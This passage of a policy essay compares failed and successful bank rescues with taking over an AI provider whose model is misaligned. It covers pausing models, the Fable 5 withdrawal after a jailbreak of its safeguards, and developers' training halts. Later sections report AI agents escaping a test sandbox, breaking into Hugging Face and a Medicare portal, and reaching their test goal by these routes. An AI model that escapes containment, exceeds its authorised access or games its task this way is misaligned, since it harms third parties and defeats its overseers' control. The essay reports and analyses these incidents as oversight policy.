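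DeGennaro and Thomson (1992), in *Capital Forbearance and Thrifts*, made a fairer comparison by following the same lenders over time. Of the 996 S&Ls that fell short of the capital rules at the end of 1979, they excluded the 44 that closed or merged during 1980 and tracked the other 952 until July 1992. To estimate the cost of prompt action, they revalued each lender's loans and deposits at 1979 market interest rates. Dealing with all 952 in 1980 would have cost about $8.4 billion, or $14.7 billion under harsher assumptions about the early losses. The 361 that regulators later closed directly cost $20.3 billion, discounted to 1980 values. That figure leaves out lenders that had merged into other S&Ls before failing, so it probably understates the cost of waiting.

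Not every insolvent lender gambled. *Troubled Savings and Loan Institutions* (DeGennaro, Lang and Thomson, 1991) examined the 300 largest S&Ls that were short of capital at the end of 1979. Ten years later, 13 per cent had recovered, 55 per cent had failed or merged, and the rest were still operating with less capital than the 1979 rules required. In the mid-1980s the lenders that recovered were reducing their risks, while the others were growing fast and taking more risk. But the two groups had behaved alike at the start of the decade, and the study concludes that financial data alone may not have been enough to tell them apart. A regulator who wanted to spare only the lenders that would recover may therefore have had no reliable way to identify them.

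Two other economists, Benston and Carhill, defended forbearance. They argued that many troubled S&Ls avoided excessive risk and that helping them recover paid off for taxpayers. Kane and Yu (1994), in *How Much Did Capital Forbearance Add to the Tab*, used the same financial reports, covering 1985 to 1989, and reached the opposite conclusion. They treated the government as an investor that had supplied the capital the insolvent S&Ls lacked. By the end of 1988 this investment had reached about $51 billion. It paid no dividends, and when an S&L recovered, most of the gain went to its private owners.

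Much of this dispute is about what to count as a cost, and forbearance looks better if the government's capital is counted as free. Kane and Yu also found some support for short delays. Between 1985 and 1988, putting off action for no more than a year would have gained money about as often as it lost money, before indirect costs. In their view, forbearance became so expensive because regulators seldom acted while a delay was showing a gain, and let most delays continue.

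### Keeping failed borrowers alive in Japan

Without any change in the official rules, Japanese banks in the 1990s avoided admitting losses by lending struggling borrowers the money to pay interest on their existing loans. Researchers call this evergreening. Suppose a bank has assets of 100 and capital of 5, and must hold capital of at least 4. It has lent 3 to a builder who can no longer afford the interest of 0.1. If the bank demands repayment and recovers only 1, it loses 2, and its capital falls to 3, below the minimum. If it instead lends the builder another 0.1, the builder pays the interest on time, the loan stays in the accounts at full value, and the bank still reports capital of 5. But the bank now has 3.1 at risk with a customer who is no better able to repay.

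Peek and Rosengren (2005) found in *Unnatural Selection* that Japanese firms in poor financial condition were more likely to get additional bank credit than healthier ones. The pattern was stronger at banks whose reported capital was close to the required minimum. A wish to avoid reporting losses explains this, because losses could have pushed those banks below the minimum. Loyalty could explain some of the lending, since many Japanese firms had a long relationship with a main bank that felt responsible for them, but it does not obviously explain why the pattern was stronger at banks with little capital to spare.

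These loans also harmed firms that had never asked for help. In *Zombie Lending and Depressed Restructuring in Japan*, Caballero, Hoshi and Kashyap (2008) use the word "zombies" for insolvent firms that survive on bank credit. Zombies kept workers and customers that would otherwise have moved to better firms. Comparing individual firms, they found that an increase in zombies reduced investment and hiring at healthy firms and widened the productivity gap between the two groups. Industries with many zombies also created fewer jobs and had lower productivity.

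Inspectors could have stopped the practice, but they were lax, and most large Japanese banks met the capital rules only because of this. Some officials denied that there was a problem. Caballero and colleagues recount that in 1997, at least five years after the bad loans had become known, the Ministry of Finance insisted that the banks would need no public money. In February 1999 a vice minister predicted that the banking problems would be over within weeks. In 2002 the financial regulator still described the banks as well capitalised.

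According to Kane and Yu, insolvent American S&Ls competed so aggressively for deposits and projects that they cut into the profits of sound ones. Rescuing the provider of a misaligned AI system could also hurt its competitors. If a government keeps the provider open and its prices low, customers have less reason to leave and investors have less reason to fund a safer rival. The rescue could then delay the replacement it was meant to allow time for, which would lengthen the earlier rule's T, the months until customers can do without the system.

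### Better ratios and riskier loans after 2008

The American rescue of 2008 added capital to over 700 firms, but many of the banks it helped seem to have become riskier.

Duchin and Sosyura (2014), in *Safer ratios, riskier portfolios*, collected data on banks that applied for the government's capital and compared how approved and rejected applicants changed after the decisions. Comparing aided banks with all others would have been misleading, because banks that never applied probably differed from those that did. They also controlled for demand for credit, using data on individual mortgages and corporate loans, in case approved banks faced different borrowers.

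After receiving the money, the approved banks made riskier loans and moved into riskier securities. Their capital ratios still improved, because most of the shift took place within a single asset class. For example, if the rules require 4 of capital for every 100 of mortgages, a bank can replace borrowers who have a 1 per cent chance of default with borrowers who have a 4 per cent chance and still need only 4. Its capital ratio stays the same even though its expected number of defaults has quadrupled.

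Slides for *Safer Ratios, Riskier Portfolios* give one measure of the overall result, the banks' beta, which describes how strongly their share prices move with the whole market. A share with a beta of 1 moves in step with the market on average. The aided banks' beta rose from 0.80 in 2008 to 1.01 in 2009, although they had less debt relative to their assets. The increase in risk was larger at banks with weaker internal governance.

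The study's finding is somewhat uncertain because officials chose which applicants to approve and may have favoured banks that were already better placed to expand. The sample also left out large banks, as Esade's *Risky business* points out, so the finding may not apply equally to banks of every size. But it does not rest on one episode. The same article, from a Spanish business school, describes later research by Del Viva and colleagues that covered 1980 to 2014 and also found that bailouts encouraged risk-taking.

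Unlike the S&Ls, these banks had real new capital, but the figure their supervisors used to judge risk improved while the risk itself grew. Safety scores for AI systems could fail in the same way. If a government made its support conditional on a higher robustness score, the provider could spend the money on passing the kinds of tests used in the score, and the system could remain just as dangerous in situations the tests do not cover.

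### The 2009 stress tests

Early in 2009 the same rescue programme turned to finding out how much capital the biggest banks lacked and making the results public. Three federal agencies examined the 19 largest bank holding companies, which together held two-thirds of the assets and more than half of the loans in the American banking system. Bernanke (2009), in *Statement by Chairman Ben S. Bernanke*, said that more than 150 examiners, economists, accountants and other specialists worked on the review. It ran from late February to early May.

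The examiners looked beyond the banks' reported capital ratios and estimated how much each bank would lose if the economy did worse than forecasters expected, and how much capital it would need to survive those losses and keep lending. They published the results on 7 May. According to headlines collected that day by beSpacific, a legal research blog, the banks could lose up to $599 billion and needed another $75 billion in capital. Ten of the 19 banks had to raise capital. GAO explains that they could get it from private investors or from a government programme created for the purpose.

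Publishing the results was also a gamble, because nobody knew beforehand whether it would calm people or start runs on the banks that did badly. But keeping them secret would have wasted much of the work. Capital protects a bank partly by reassuring the people who lend to it and trade with it, which it can do only if they believe the bank has it. In 2009 a lender who suspected that some large banks were insolvent, without knowing which, had reason to avoid all of them. The published figures gave investors a specific shortfall for each bank, which they could compare with their own estimates before deciding whether to buy its shares. The government programme made the figures more credible, since regulators who have money ready for a weak bank have less reason to pretend that it is strong.

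It is hard to say how much the stress tests contributed to the recovery that followed, because the Federal Reserve was also supporting the economy in many other ways. The tests don't contradict Duchin and Sosyura, who studied mostly smaller banks. But the tests were meant to find the banks' losses and publish estimates of them, which the other rescues failed to do. The S&L regulators rewrote the accounts to hide losses, Japanese inspectors let the banks hide them, and the capital ratios of 2008 missed the new risks.

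### What a cure requires

These cases show that the claim that money cures a bank needs qualifying. A rescue removes the danger if it supplies what was missing, it supplies enough of it, and outsiders can check that the repair has worked.

| Case | Could money supply what was missing? | Was there enough? | Could outsiders check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&Ls in the early 1980s | Yes | No, most stayed open without new capital | No, new accounting rules hid the losses |
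| Japanese banks in the 1990s | Yes | No, banks avoided admitting what they needed | No, inspections were lax |
| Aided US banks after 2008 | Yes | Ratios improved, but risk rose | Only in part, as the ratios missed the added risk |
| Large US banks in the 2009 tests | Yes | Regulators set the amount to cover a severe downturn | Yes, from published results |
| Provider with a misaligned system | No known payment does so | Nobody can say how much would be enough | No agreed measure exists |

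The bank rescues that left the danger in place involved too little money, too little checking, or both. Regulators could have corrected each of them by finding the losses, adding capital and publishing the figures. In early 1983 the government could have dealt with the insolvent S&Ls for roughly $25 billion, and it chose not to even though it knew what kind of remedy to buy.

A government facing a misaligned system lacks that option. It can fund neglected safety work, but funding cannot guarantee a way to correct the system's aims. The two cases therefore still differ, though the failed bank rescues make the difference smaller.

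When a government gives money to the provider of a misaligned system and lets the system keep running, S&L forbearance is a much closer financial precedent than a successful recapitalisation. The organisation stays open and its accounts look healthier, but the original fault remains while officials wait for something outside their control to fix it. The S&L regulators were waiting for interest rates to fall, and AI officials would be waiting for a scientific advance.

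Interest rates fell, as the S&L regulators had hoped, but their plan still failed. By then, many of the lenders had begun to replace their interest-rate losses with losses on bad property loans. A method for correcting a misaligned AI system could also arrive late, after the provider had connected the system to thousands more customers or used it to help train a successor with the same fault.

S&L owners gambled because they had already lost everything. The shareholders of a profitable AI provider have a great deal to lose, but they can have a similar incentive if their company might do far more harm than they can lose. Suppose the company is worth 100, its system earns 2 a month, and each month carries a 1 per cent chance of damage worth 1,000. The expected damage is 10 a month. The shareholders can lose at most their 100, so their expected loss is 1 a month. Continuing therefore earns them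 a net 1 a month, while everyone else bears an expected loss of 9, and the shareholders will favour continuing even if the company is entirely solvent. Concern for other people or fear of prosecution might hold them back, as something evidently held back the S&Ls that never gambled.

Forbearance worked better in a similar scheme that the FDIC ran in the 1980s for mutual savings banks, which had the same trouble with old mortgages and rising rates. The national commission that studied the crisis attributed the better results partly to a more limited use of accounting devices and partly to restrictions on the banks' growth. Together with Kane and Yu's finding about short delays, this suggests some terms for officials who decide to let a misaligned system run for a while. They could forbid the provider to add customers or give the system more autonomy, require it to publish what it knows about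 the fault, and set a date in advance when the system stops unless someone has shown that it is safe. These terms would not fix the fault, but they would keep the eventual damage from growing as the S&L losses did.

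## Rescue as a takeover that pauses the dangerous system

In 1984 the FDIC paid Continental's bills and also took control of the bank. A government that took over an AI provider on similar terms could order the engineers to switch off the misaligned model and spend public money only on keeping the rest of the company going. A model does no harm while nobody is running it, so this kind of rescue would suspend the hazard instead of prolonging it. Bank regulators already have a procedure for taking control of a failing firm without cutting off its customers.

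### From closure on Friday to reopening on Monday

American regulators prefer to close a bank on a Friday so they have the weekend to prepare for its customers. Silicon Valley Bank's failure in March 2023 followed most of the usual steps.

1. FDIC staff study the failing bank's books, normally in secret, and invite healthier banks to bid for it. Silicon Valley Bank left little time for this, because its depositors tried to withdraw $42 billion on Thursday 9 March alone.
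2. The authority that licensed the bank closes it and appoints the FDIC as receiver, which gives the FDIC the powers of the shareholders, directors and managers. California's regulator did this on the Friday morning.
3. The receiver moves the deposits and useful assets to a buyer. If it has no buyer, it moves them to a bridge bank, a temporary bank whose board the FDIC appoints. The shareholders' claims stay behind with the old company, and the receiver can cancel contracts that it finds burdensome.
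4. The authorities tell the public who will get paid. On the Sunday they promised to protect all of Silicon Valley Bank's depositors, including those above the insurance limit.
5. The bank reopens. On the Monday customers could reach all their money at a bridge bank with a new chief executive.
6. The FDIC sells the bridge bank when it can. First Citizens, a bank from North Carolina, took over the deposits and loans two weeks later.

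Congress first let the FDIC create bridge banks in 1987, so regulators could not use one for Continental. The procedure works because depositors lose nothing when their accounts move to the bridge bank, and a business can pay the same wages from its new account as it could from its old one.

### The same weekend at an AI provider

Suppose a similar law covered the provider whose main model hides flaws in customers' code and whose lenders are pulling out. On Friday evening an administrator takes over the board's powers. The most urgent job is to secure the model weights. Security staff list every copy, including those on rented computers, replace the access keys, and block further copying.

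Engineers then halt training. Developers save a training run's progress at intervals, so they can stop it and resume later with little loss. The engineers also stop using the misaligned model to train a successor, and withdraw it from customers and the provider's own staff. Internal use is easy to overlook, but Mehta points out that developers often run their most capable versions internally before releasing anything.

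Over the weekend the engineers redirect customers' requests to an older model. Customers keep their accounts, and the provider tells them which model they are now using. On Monday the provider opens with a less capable service and uses public money to pay its staff and suppliers. This gives the administrator time to find out whether anyone can repair the misaligned model.

This could work better than a bank resolution in one respect, because weights on a disconnected disk do nothing, while a bad loan may keep losing value in the receiver's hands. A full pause brings p, the monthly chance of serious damage in the earlier rule for how long a system may run, close to zero. The older model reduces S, the harm from stopping.

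### What could happen without a takeover

Refusing to rescue the provider would not shut down its model. The weights are probably among the company's most valuable assets, and a bankruptcy court has to protect creditors' interests, so it might sell the weights to the highest bidder. Security could weaken before then, as unpaid staff leave with knowledge of the company's systems or with copies of the model.

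Even well-funded companies find it hard to prevent the theft of model weights. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a RAND finding that stopping determined states from stealing weights may be impossible without government help. A disorderly failure could therefore turn a model controlled by one company into several copies that nobody can recall.

This argument relies on reasoning about incentives because no leading AI developer has yet failed in this way. The nearest evidence is Ohlrogge's study of polluters, which suggests that the danger comes in the months before a failure and that formal proceedings can help. The argument also doesn't justify a full rescue, because a government could pay the security staff, buy the weights to lock them up or destroy them, and let shareholders and lenders take their losses.

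### Switching off Claude Fable 5

The US government forced the withdrawal of a leading model in June 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It also gave selected organisations Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to defend computer systems. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees.

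Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that the company was disabling both models for every customer because it could not otherwise be sure of complying. Its other models kept running. By 9.59 pm, according to AI Central's newsletter article *Grounded*, programs that called either model received an error message directing them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The withdrawal had taken less than five hours.

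Officials acted after researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way around Fable's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts the government's case as given by David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, who said that the method could make a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic, however, described a narrow technique that had exposed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities.

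Users who could work with an older model were able to switch at once. In *Anthropic Pulled Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, RAXXO Studios describes moving its automated work to Opus 4.8. Others lost more. CEPA, a Washington think tank, argues that the order hurt people who were using the models to defend against cyberattacks. An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, says users abroad lost trust that will be hard to rebuild. A Japanese laboratory soon advertised its own model as free of export-control risk.

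The department lifted the order on 30 June, after 18 days, and public access returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocks the Amazon technique in over 99 per cent of cases. Fable passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8.

So a provider can withdraw its best model within hours and stay in business. But Fable had been public for only three days, and few organisations could have come to depend on it. Anthropic was not insolvent, and its managers stayed in charge. The officials worried about people misusing the model, whereas a misaligned system is dangerous even when its users mean well.

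They also had a specific flaw that both sides could test, so it was clear when the suspension should end. Nobody has a comparable test for whether a model's aims are now right, so a pause for misalignment could last indefinitely, or end because people had grown tired of it.

### When an older model is no substitute

Resolution is meant to keep a bank's vital functions going, but pausing a model interrupts a vital function. A customer who switched to the new model last month can probably switch back, but a hospital that has rebuilt its record-keeping around the new model may find that the older one makes too many mistakes. The older model therefore becomes a less useful fallback as customers find more tasks that only the new one can do. The provider may also have retired its older models to free up computers for the new one.

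An older model can also share the fault, because developers often build successive models from similar data by similar methods. In the case of the Fable suspension, Anthropic checked whether other models could reproduce the one working attack in the Amazon report, and every model it tried could, including Opus 4.8 and the less capable Haiku 4.5. Anthropic took this as evidence that the finding was minor. But if the finding was serious, customers had moved to a model with the same problem, and the suspension achieved little.

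Switching can be worthwhile even when officials suspect a shared fault. Suppose they think there is a 40 per cent chance that the older model has it, in which case the older model also has a 1 per cent monthly chance of doing serious damage. The chance of damage within T months is then

0.4 × (1 − 0.99^T).

With S still at 100 and the harm from serious damage at 1,000, stopping the older model too becomes the better choice once this chance exceeds 10 per cent. The chance reaches that level after about 29 months, compared with 10.5 months for the misaligned model. The older model might also do less damage because it is less capable. But the extra time depends on the 40 per cent figure, which officials would find hard to defend.

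An administrator could instead buy access to a rival's model. That model may be less likely to share the fault, but customers would struggle to adapt to it over a weekend.

### The companies' own pauses

A developer can halt training, its own use of a model, or the public service. If it halts only training, customers can keep using the models already released, and if it only withdraws a model from the public, its own engineers can still use it. The order on Fable 5 restricted foreigners' access but did not forbid Anthropic's American staff to use the model or train its successor.

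Most of the halts developers announced in 2026 concerned training. After security incidents involving its agents, OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that this pause lasted two weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused training in its riskier environments for several weeks.

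OpenAI announced a broader pause in September. *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that the company would resume training only once it was confident it had additional safeguards. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (Reuters, 2026) then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. On 2 December, *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that Anthropic had pushed back its release schedule and delayed the initial training of its next model by six weeks.

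These halts are evidence that a developer can stop training for weeks and survive. As far as the reports show, none of the halts involved withdrawing a model that customers already relied on. A takeover would have to do that, which harms a provider far more than a pause in training.

### Who pays while the model is off

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in $16.3 billion and spent $2.4 billion on serving customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), which draws on the accounts the company published before selling shares to the public. Training, research and internal use accounted for at least $5.9 billion of its computing bill.

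Pausing training for a month wouldn't reduce that month's income, although customers might leave later if rivals kept improving. Stopping all service for a month would lose the provider about $3.8 billion of income at the second quarter's rate, and save perhaps half a billion dollars in serving costs.

Many other costs would continue. The $518 billion figure that Common Dreams cited for computing commitments comes from a Reuters report of 29 September 2026, which CNA carried as *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. Reuters had seen a confidential version of the company's investor prospectus, in which Anthropic divided the spending among six partners.

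| Partner | Amount | Can Anthropic cancel? |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (equipment leases) | $161.2 billion | Largely not |
| Google | At least $111.1 billion | No, it pays regardless of use |
| Amazon | $110 billion | No, it pays regardless of use |
| Microsoft | $31.4 billion | Only if Microsoft breaks the contract |
| xAI | Up to $84.5 billion | Largely yes, with 90 days' notice |
| AMD | Over $20 billion | Not reported |

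Roughly 80 per cent of the total consists of commitments to Broadcom, Google, Amazon and Microsoft that Anthropic cannot cancel or must pay regardless of use. Even under the xAI agreement, a pause shorter than 90 days would save no money.

Another Reuters article, published in The Korea Times as *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026), places the whole $518 billion in the coming year, which cannot be right because the contracts run to 2036. Later totals are higher. UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* (2026), relaying a Fortune report, gives a range of $542 billion to $567 billion. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) notes that the public filing of 26 October conceals the total and that estimates made on different bases are not interchangeable.

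Anthropic's customers have promised it much less. The company warned investors that many of its largest clients had no long-term contract and could stop spending, The Korea Times reported. Two customers supplied nearly a quarter of its revenue in 2025. A pause could therefore cut its income within weeks, while most of its computing bills continued for years.

To see how much a fallback model is worth in this position, suppose a provider earns 10 a month, spends 1.5 on serving customers, and owes 8 in wages and computing contracts whatever happens.

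| | Income | Serving costs | Fixed costs | Monthly result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main model running | 10 | 1.5 | 8 | +0.5 |
| Older model keeps 60% of income | 6 | 0.9 | 8 | −2.9 |
| No service at all | 0 | 0 | 8 | −8 |

A nine-month pause would require about 26 in outside money if the older model stayed in service, and about 72 if it didn't. Private lenders might refuse to provide either amount because nobody could tell them when the main model would return. In this case, a bailout would help address the hazard by paying to keep the main model off. Managers who expected such help would also have less reason to hide a fault or delay a pause.

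Most of the money would go to the companies that own the computers, and developers who expected the state to pay for idle machines might sign even larger contracts. Common Dreams proposes a legal power to pause training or deployment regardless of such contracts. If the law also released the developer from paying, suppliers would bear the cost of a pause and would probably charge more for that risk. They could recover some of the loss by renting out the idle machines, but the new tenant might well be a rival developer, so the pause could speed up that company's training.

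The form of the takeover also affects how much it costs. In an American bankruptcy, a company can reject contracts that still have years to run, including ones it could not otherwise cancel. The supplier then has a claim for damages alongside other unsecured creditors and often recovers only part of it.

A government that keeps the provider out of bankruptcy would have to pay such contracts in full or renegotiate them. If it took control through insolvency proceedings, it could drop the contracts for training and keep enough computers to run the older model, as a bank receiver can keep useful contracts and drop burdensome ones. Taxpayers would then have much less to pay.

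### What officials might do with the model

A bank receiver can usually find an experienced banker to run a bridge bank. But few people outside an AI provider understand its models, and a takeover could drive away the employees who do. Rozenshtein warns that export controls on the weights could deny access to some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the problem, because they are foreign.

The decision may also be hasty. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department's under secretary for export controls, told a House committee that no interagency review preceded the order that switched off Fable 5 and that none was required (S&P Global, 2026). The department's own specialists at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Fable's old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

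Officials might also want the model for themselves. Financial Express' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's powerful AI models* describes an earlier dispute in which Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government put the company on a national security blacklist. The National Security Agency reportedly lost its own access to Mythos because of the June order.

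On 26 June the government let more than 100 trusted companies and institutions use Mythos again, days before the public got Fable back, although Mythos had fewer safeguards. An innocent explanation is that the government knew who these users were. But an administrator in charge of a misaligned model could similarly withdraw it from the public but keep it for the intelligence agencies, where the hazard would continue unseen by outsiders. If the state also held shares in the provider, it would have a financial reason to restart the public service.

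Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether a government should run AI development, but warns that a careless state project could be worse for national security than leaving development to companies. Her safeguards include risk thresholds that leaders set in advance, and emergency pauses that either leaders or technical staff can trigger. Before each new stage, the project would also have to show a board of technical experts, with binding authority from Congress, that it was safe. If a takeover followed the same plan, the agency that wanted to use the model would not decide when to restart it.

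### Legal powers to stop a model

Much of the weekend takeover has no legal basis in the United States. No American agency can become the receiver of an AI developer as the FDIC can with a bank. Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the government also has neither a trusted process for evaluating security risks nor proportionate remedies for them, so it resorts to blunt measures.

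In June the department used export law, for the first time, to control access to an AI model. Rozenshtein finds this authority plausible on its face. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more doubtful. Releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export, but a person who sends Fable a question never sees its weights or source code. Regulators have treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department also relied on a rule about military intelligence users from particular countries, yet restricted all foreign nationals. On 23 June the company Legion Legaltech sued the government over the order.

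Export law would be a strange way to stop a misaligned system. The order became a worldwide shutdown because Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign. A provider that could tell would have been free to keep serving Americans.

Hastings-Woodhouse mentions a stronger possibility, the Defense Production Act, which lets the president control the distribution of essential supplies and compel companies to accept defence contracts. The government might in effect ban advanced AI training outside its own project by monopolising the necessary computers, though lawyers dispute whether this would work without Congress or the courts. A bipartisan bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would make companies build shutdown mechanisms into their systems, according to *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it*, a Washington Examiner opinion article opposing the bill. Although AI laboratories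 had asked for binding limits, VandeHei and Allen found that Congress had passed no new law on the matter by early December.

The European Union has a clearer power to remove a model from its market. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Article 93 lets it ask a provider to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the provider does not comply, the Commission can fine it under Article 101 up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher.

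Last year's turnover is a small base for calculating a fast-growing company's fine. Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was nearly $4.6 billion, so the largest possible fine in 2026 would be about $138 million, little more than a day's revenue at its second-quarter pace.

The Commission cannot install new managers or pay the company's suppliers. A recall in Europe would not stop the provider from serving customers elsewhere, and it might not affect internal use. Mehta notes that tools a developer never intends to put on the market remain largely outside any formal rules.

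### Living wills for AI models

Since the 2008 crisis, regulators have required large banks to write living wills, which set out how the authorities could wind up the bank without a bailout if it failed. Mehta proposes an AI equivalent, in which developers would plan how to retire a dangerous model or shut it down in an emergency. Writing the plan would reveal hidden dependencies before a crisis. Working groups independent of the developer would have instructions ready for steps such as isolating a model from networks and revoking access to it.

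Some developers' safety policies used to contain commitments to pause, but Mehta observes that Anthropic replaced its own in 2026 with safety roadmaps and risk reports. He sees this as a reason to require formal plans.

A useful plan would cover what an administrator needs to know on Friday evening: where every copy of the weights is, who can disable it, which older model would take over, and how many customers that model could serve. It would also identify the customers who could not cope with a day's interruption and estimate how long the company could pay its bills with its main model off. Writing the plan early would give the developer a chance to negotiate pause clauses into new computing contracts before suppliers had a particular pause in mind.

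Even a detailed plan may go unused. In March 2023 the Swiss authorities had a resolution plan ready for Credit Suisse, but they feared using it would set off a wider crisis, so they arranged a state-supported sale to UBS instead. Officials would have more confidence in a shutdown plan they had seen work. A provider could switch off its main model for an hour, on a date announced to customers in advance, and record which customers could not carry on without it.

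## How much time rescuers have

In a real emergency, unlike a shutdown drill scheduled in advance, somebody first has to notice that something is wrong. The common worry that an AI crisis would move too fast for procedures borrowed from banking could refer to any of four intervals, and a crisis can be quick in one and slow in another.

- **Detection** runs from the start of the harm until someone who could act on it notices.
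- **Decision** runs from then until someone with authority chooses what to do.
- **Effect** runs from that choice until it works.
- **Recovery** runs from then until the people who relied on the institution have a normal service again.

Harm here means the damage itself, such as a run or a break-in, and not the older fault behind it.

### Silicon Valley Bank, 9 to 13 March 2023

Silicon Valley Bank had about $209 billion of assets and $175 billion of deposits at the end of 2022, according to a fact sheet by the House Financial Services Committee Democrats (2023). The run and the rescue together took less than five days.

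- **Thursday.** Depositors tried to withdraw $42 billion, about 24 per cent of the year-end total. By close of business the bank's cash balance was minus $958 million, as Fortune (2023) reported from the California regulator's order.
- **Friday.** Customers tried to take out another $100 billion. Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, revealed that figure at a hearing covered in NBC Palm Springs' *Takeaways from the Senate hearing on recent bank failures* (2023). After the regulator closed the bank that morning, the FDIC drew a record $40 billion from its funds at the Treasury, according to Kitco's *Tech pressure, Yellen everywhere* (2023).
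- **Saturday and Sunday.** FDIC officials later told senators that they had received offers for the bank but had no time to complete a sale, according to a second article from Fortune (2023). On Sunday the government promised to protect every deposit, and the Federal Reserve prepared emergency loans so that other banks could pay depositors without selling assets.
- **Monday.** The bank reopened.

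Bank crises have also become faster. Continental Illinois lost 30 per cent of its funding over ten days in 1984. In 2023, Silicon Valley Bank's depositors asked for $142 billion over two days, or 81 per cent of the bank's deposits at the end of 2022.

The bank could see this run as it happened, because it received every withdrawal request immediately and the total showed how bad things were. The weakness behind the run was older, and people already knew enough to have acted on it months earlier. The Washington Times (2023) reported that Barr blamed managers for neglecting "clear interest-rate risk and clear liquidity risk", while senators blamed the regulators for being unprepared.

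Regulators had a weekend to work out the guarantee, while the bank was closed and paying nobody, and the guarantee ended the run. Fear about other banks took longer to fade. Axios' *Timeline* (2023) records that shares in First Republic, another Californian bank, fell 60 per cent the following Monday.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into computer systems. It ran them as agents, which use tools and work through long tasks unattended, in a closed environment with some safeguards switched off. OpenAI's August technical report describes how the agents got out through Artifactory, an internal store of software packages. They then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for download, to look for material that would help them solve the test.

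OpenAI had earlier chances to prevent this. In late May one of its teams saw an agent using the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents scanning the internal network. Staff traced the scanning to a cybersecurity test and found agents using Artifactory to pass messages and reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. Mehta warns that discovering a risk is not the same as acting on it, and here two weeks passed between the alert and the attack.

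After the agents' activity had crashed Artifactory, staff found on 5 July that agents had taken control of it. Staff took it offline the same day, had a rebuilt version running by 01:16 UTC on 6 July, and resumed the tests on the 7th. At 00:06 on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the rebuild, an agent reached the internet again. The rebuild had closed the route that staff knew about, but the agents found others. OpenAI decided quickly this time, but it restarted the tests before it had solved the problem.

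The attack on Hugging Face took hours, and the weekend pause that helps bank regulators did not interrupt it. At 04:38 on Saturday 11 July, a Hugging Face server opened a booby-trapped dataset and returned secret credentials. By 16:07 agents were running commands on the company's servers, and less than 13 hours later they had administrator access to several of its computer clusters. They continued taking credentials and source code until 13 July.

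AI software that sorts security alerts helped Hugging Face notice the break-in. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that AI agents then analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, work that would usually take days. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. Hugging Face told the public on 16 July, without knowing whose model was responsible.

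OpenAI didn't know either. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer and asked whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, at 12:03 UTC, a monitoring tool flagged odd activity in OpenAI's research systems, and at 17:37 staff began stopping the test runs. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, took control of a machine that Artifactory ran on, and solved their test problem three minutes before the shutdown began.

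The alert concerned this new activity, and OpenAI found the connection to the earlier attack almost by accident. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that on 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials it had found during its investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them, and OpenAI realised that both companies were investigating the same incident.

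Much of this timing depends on OpenAI's own account. Two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, also examined the attack, but OpenAI asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excludes both the June alert and the response in late July. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner, and it had no obvious reason to invent this admission.

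### The Medicare portal

In June, before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI asked another agent to find out how much the government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, Australia. *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (News, 2026) reports that the agent had trouble finding the answer and got into non-public parts of a statistics portal run by Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The agent opened internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent reached any patient's records.

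OpenAI discovered this only because the Hugging Face attack had prompted it to search billions of old test and training runs. Emails and messages tabled in the Australian parliament show what happened next, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives the sequence in Australian time.

- **19 June, 4 to 5 am** (still 18 June in the United States). The agent broke into the portal.
- **12 August.** By this date OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident.
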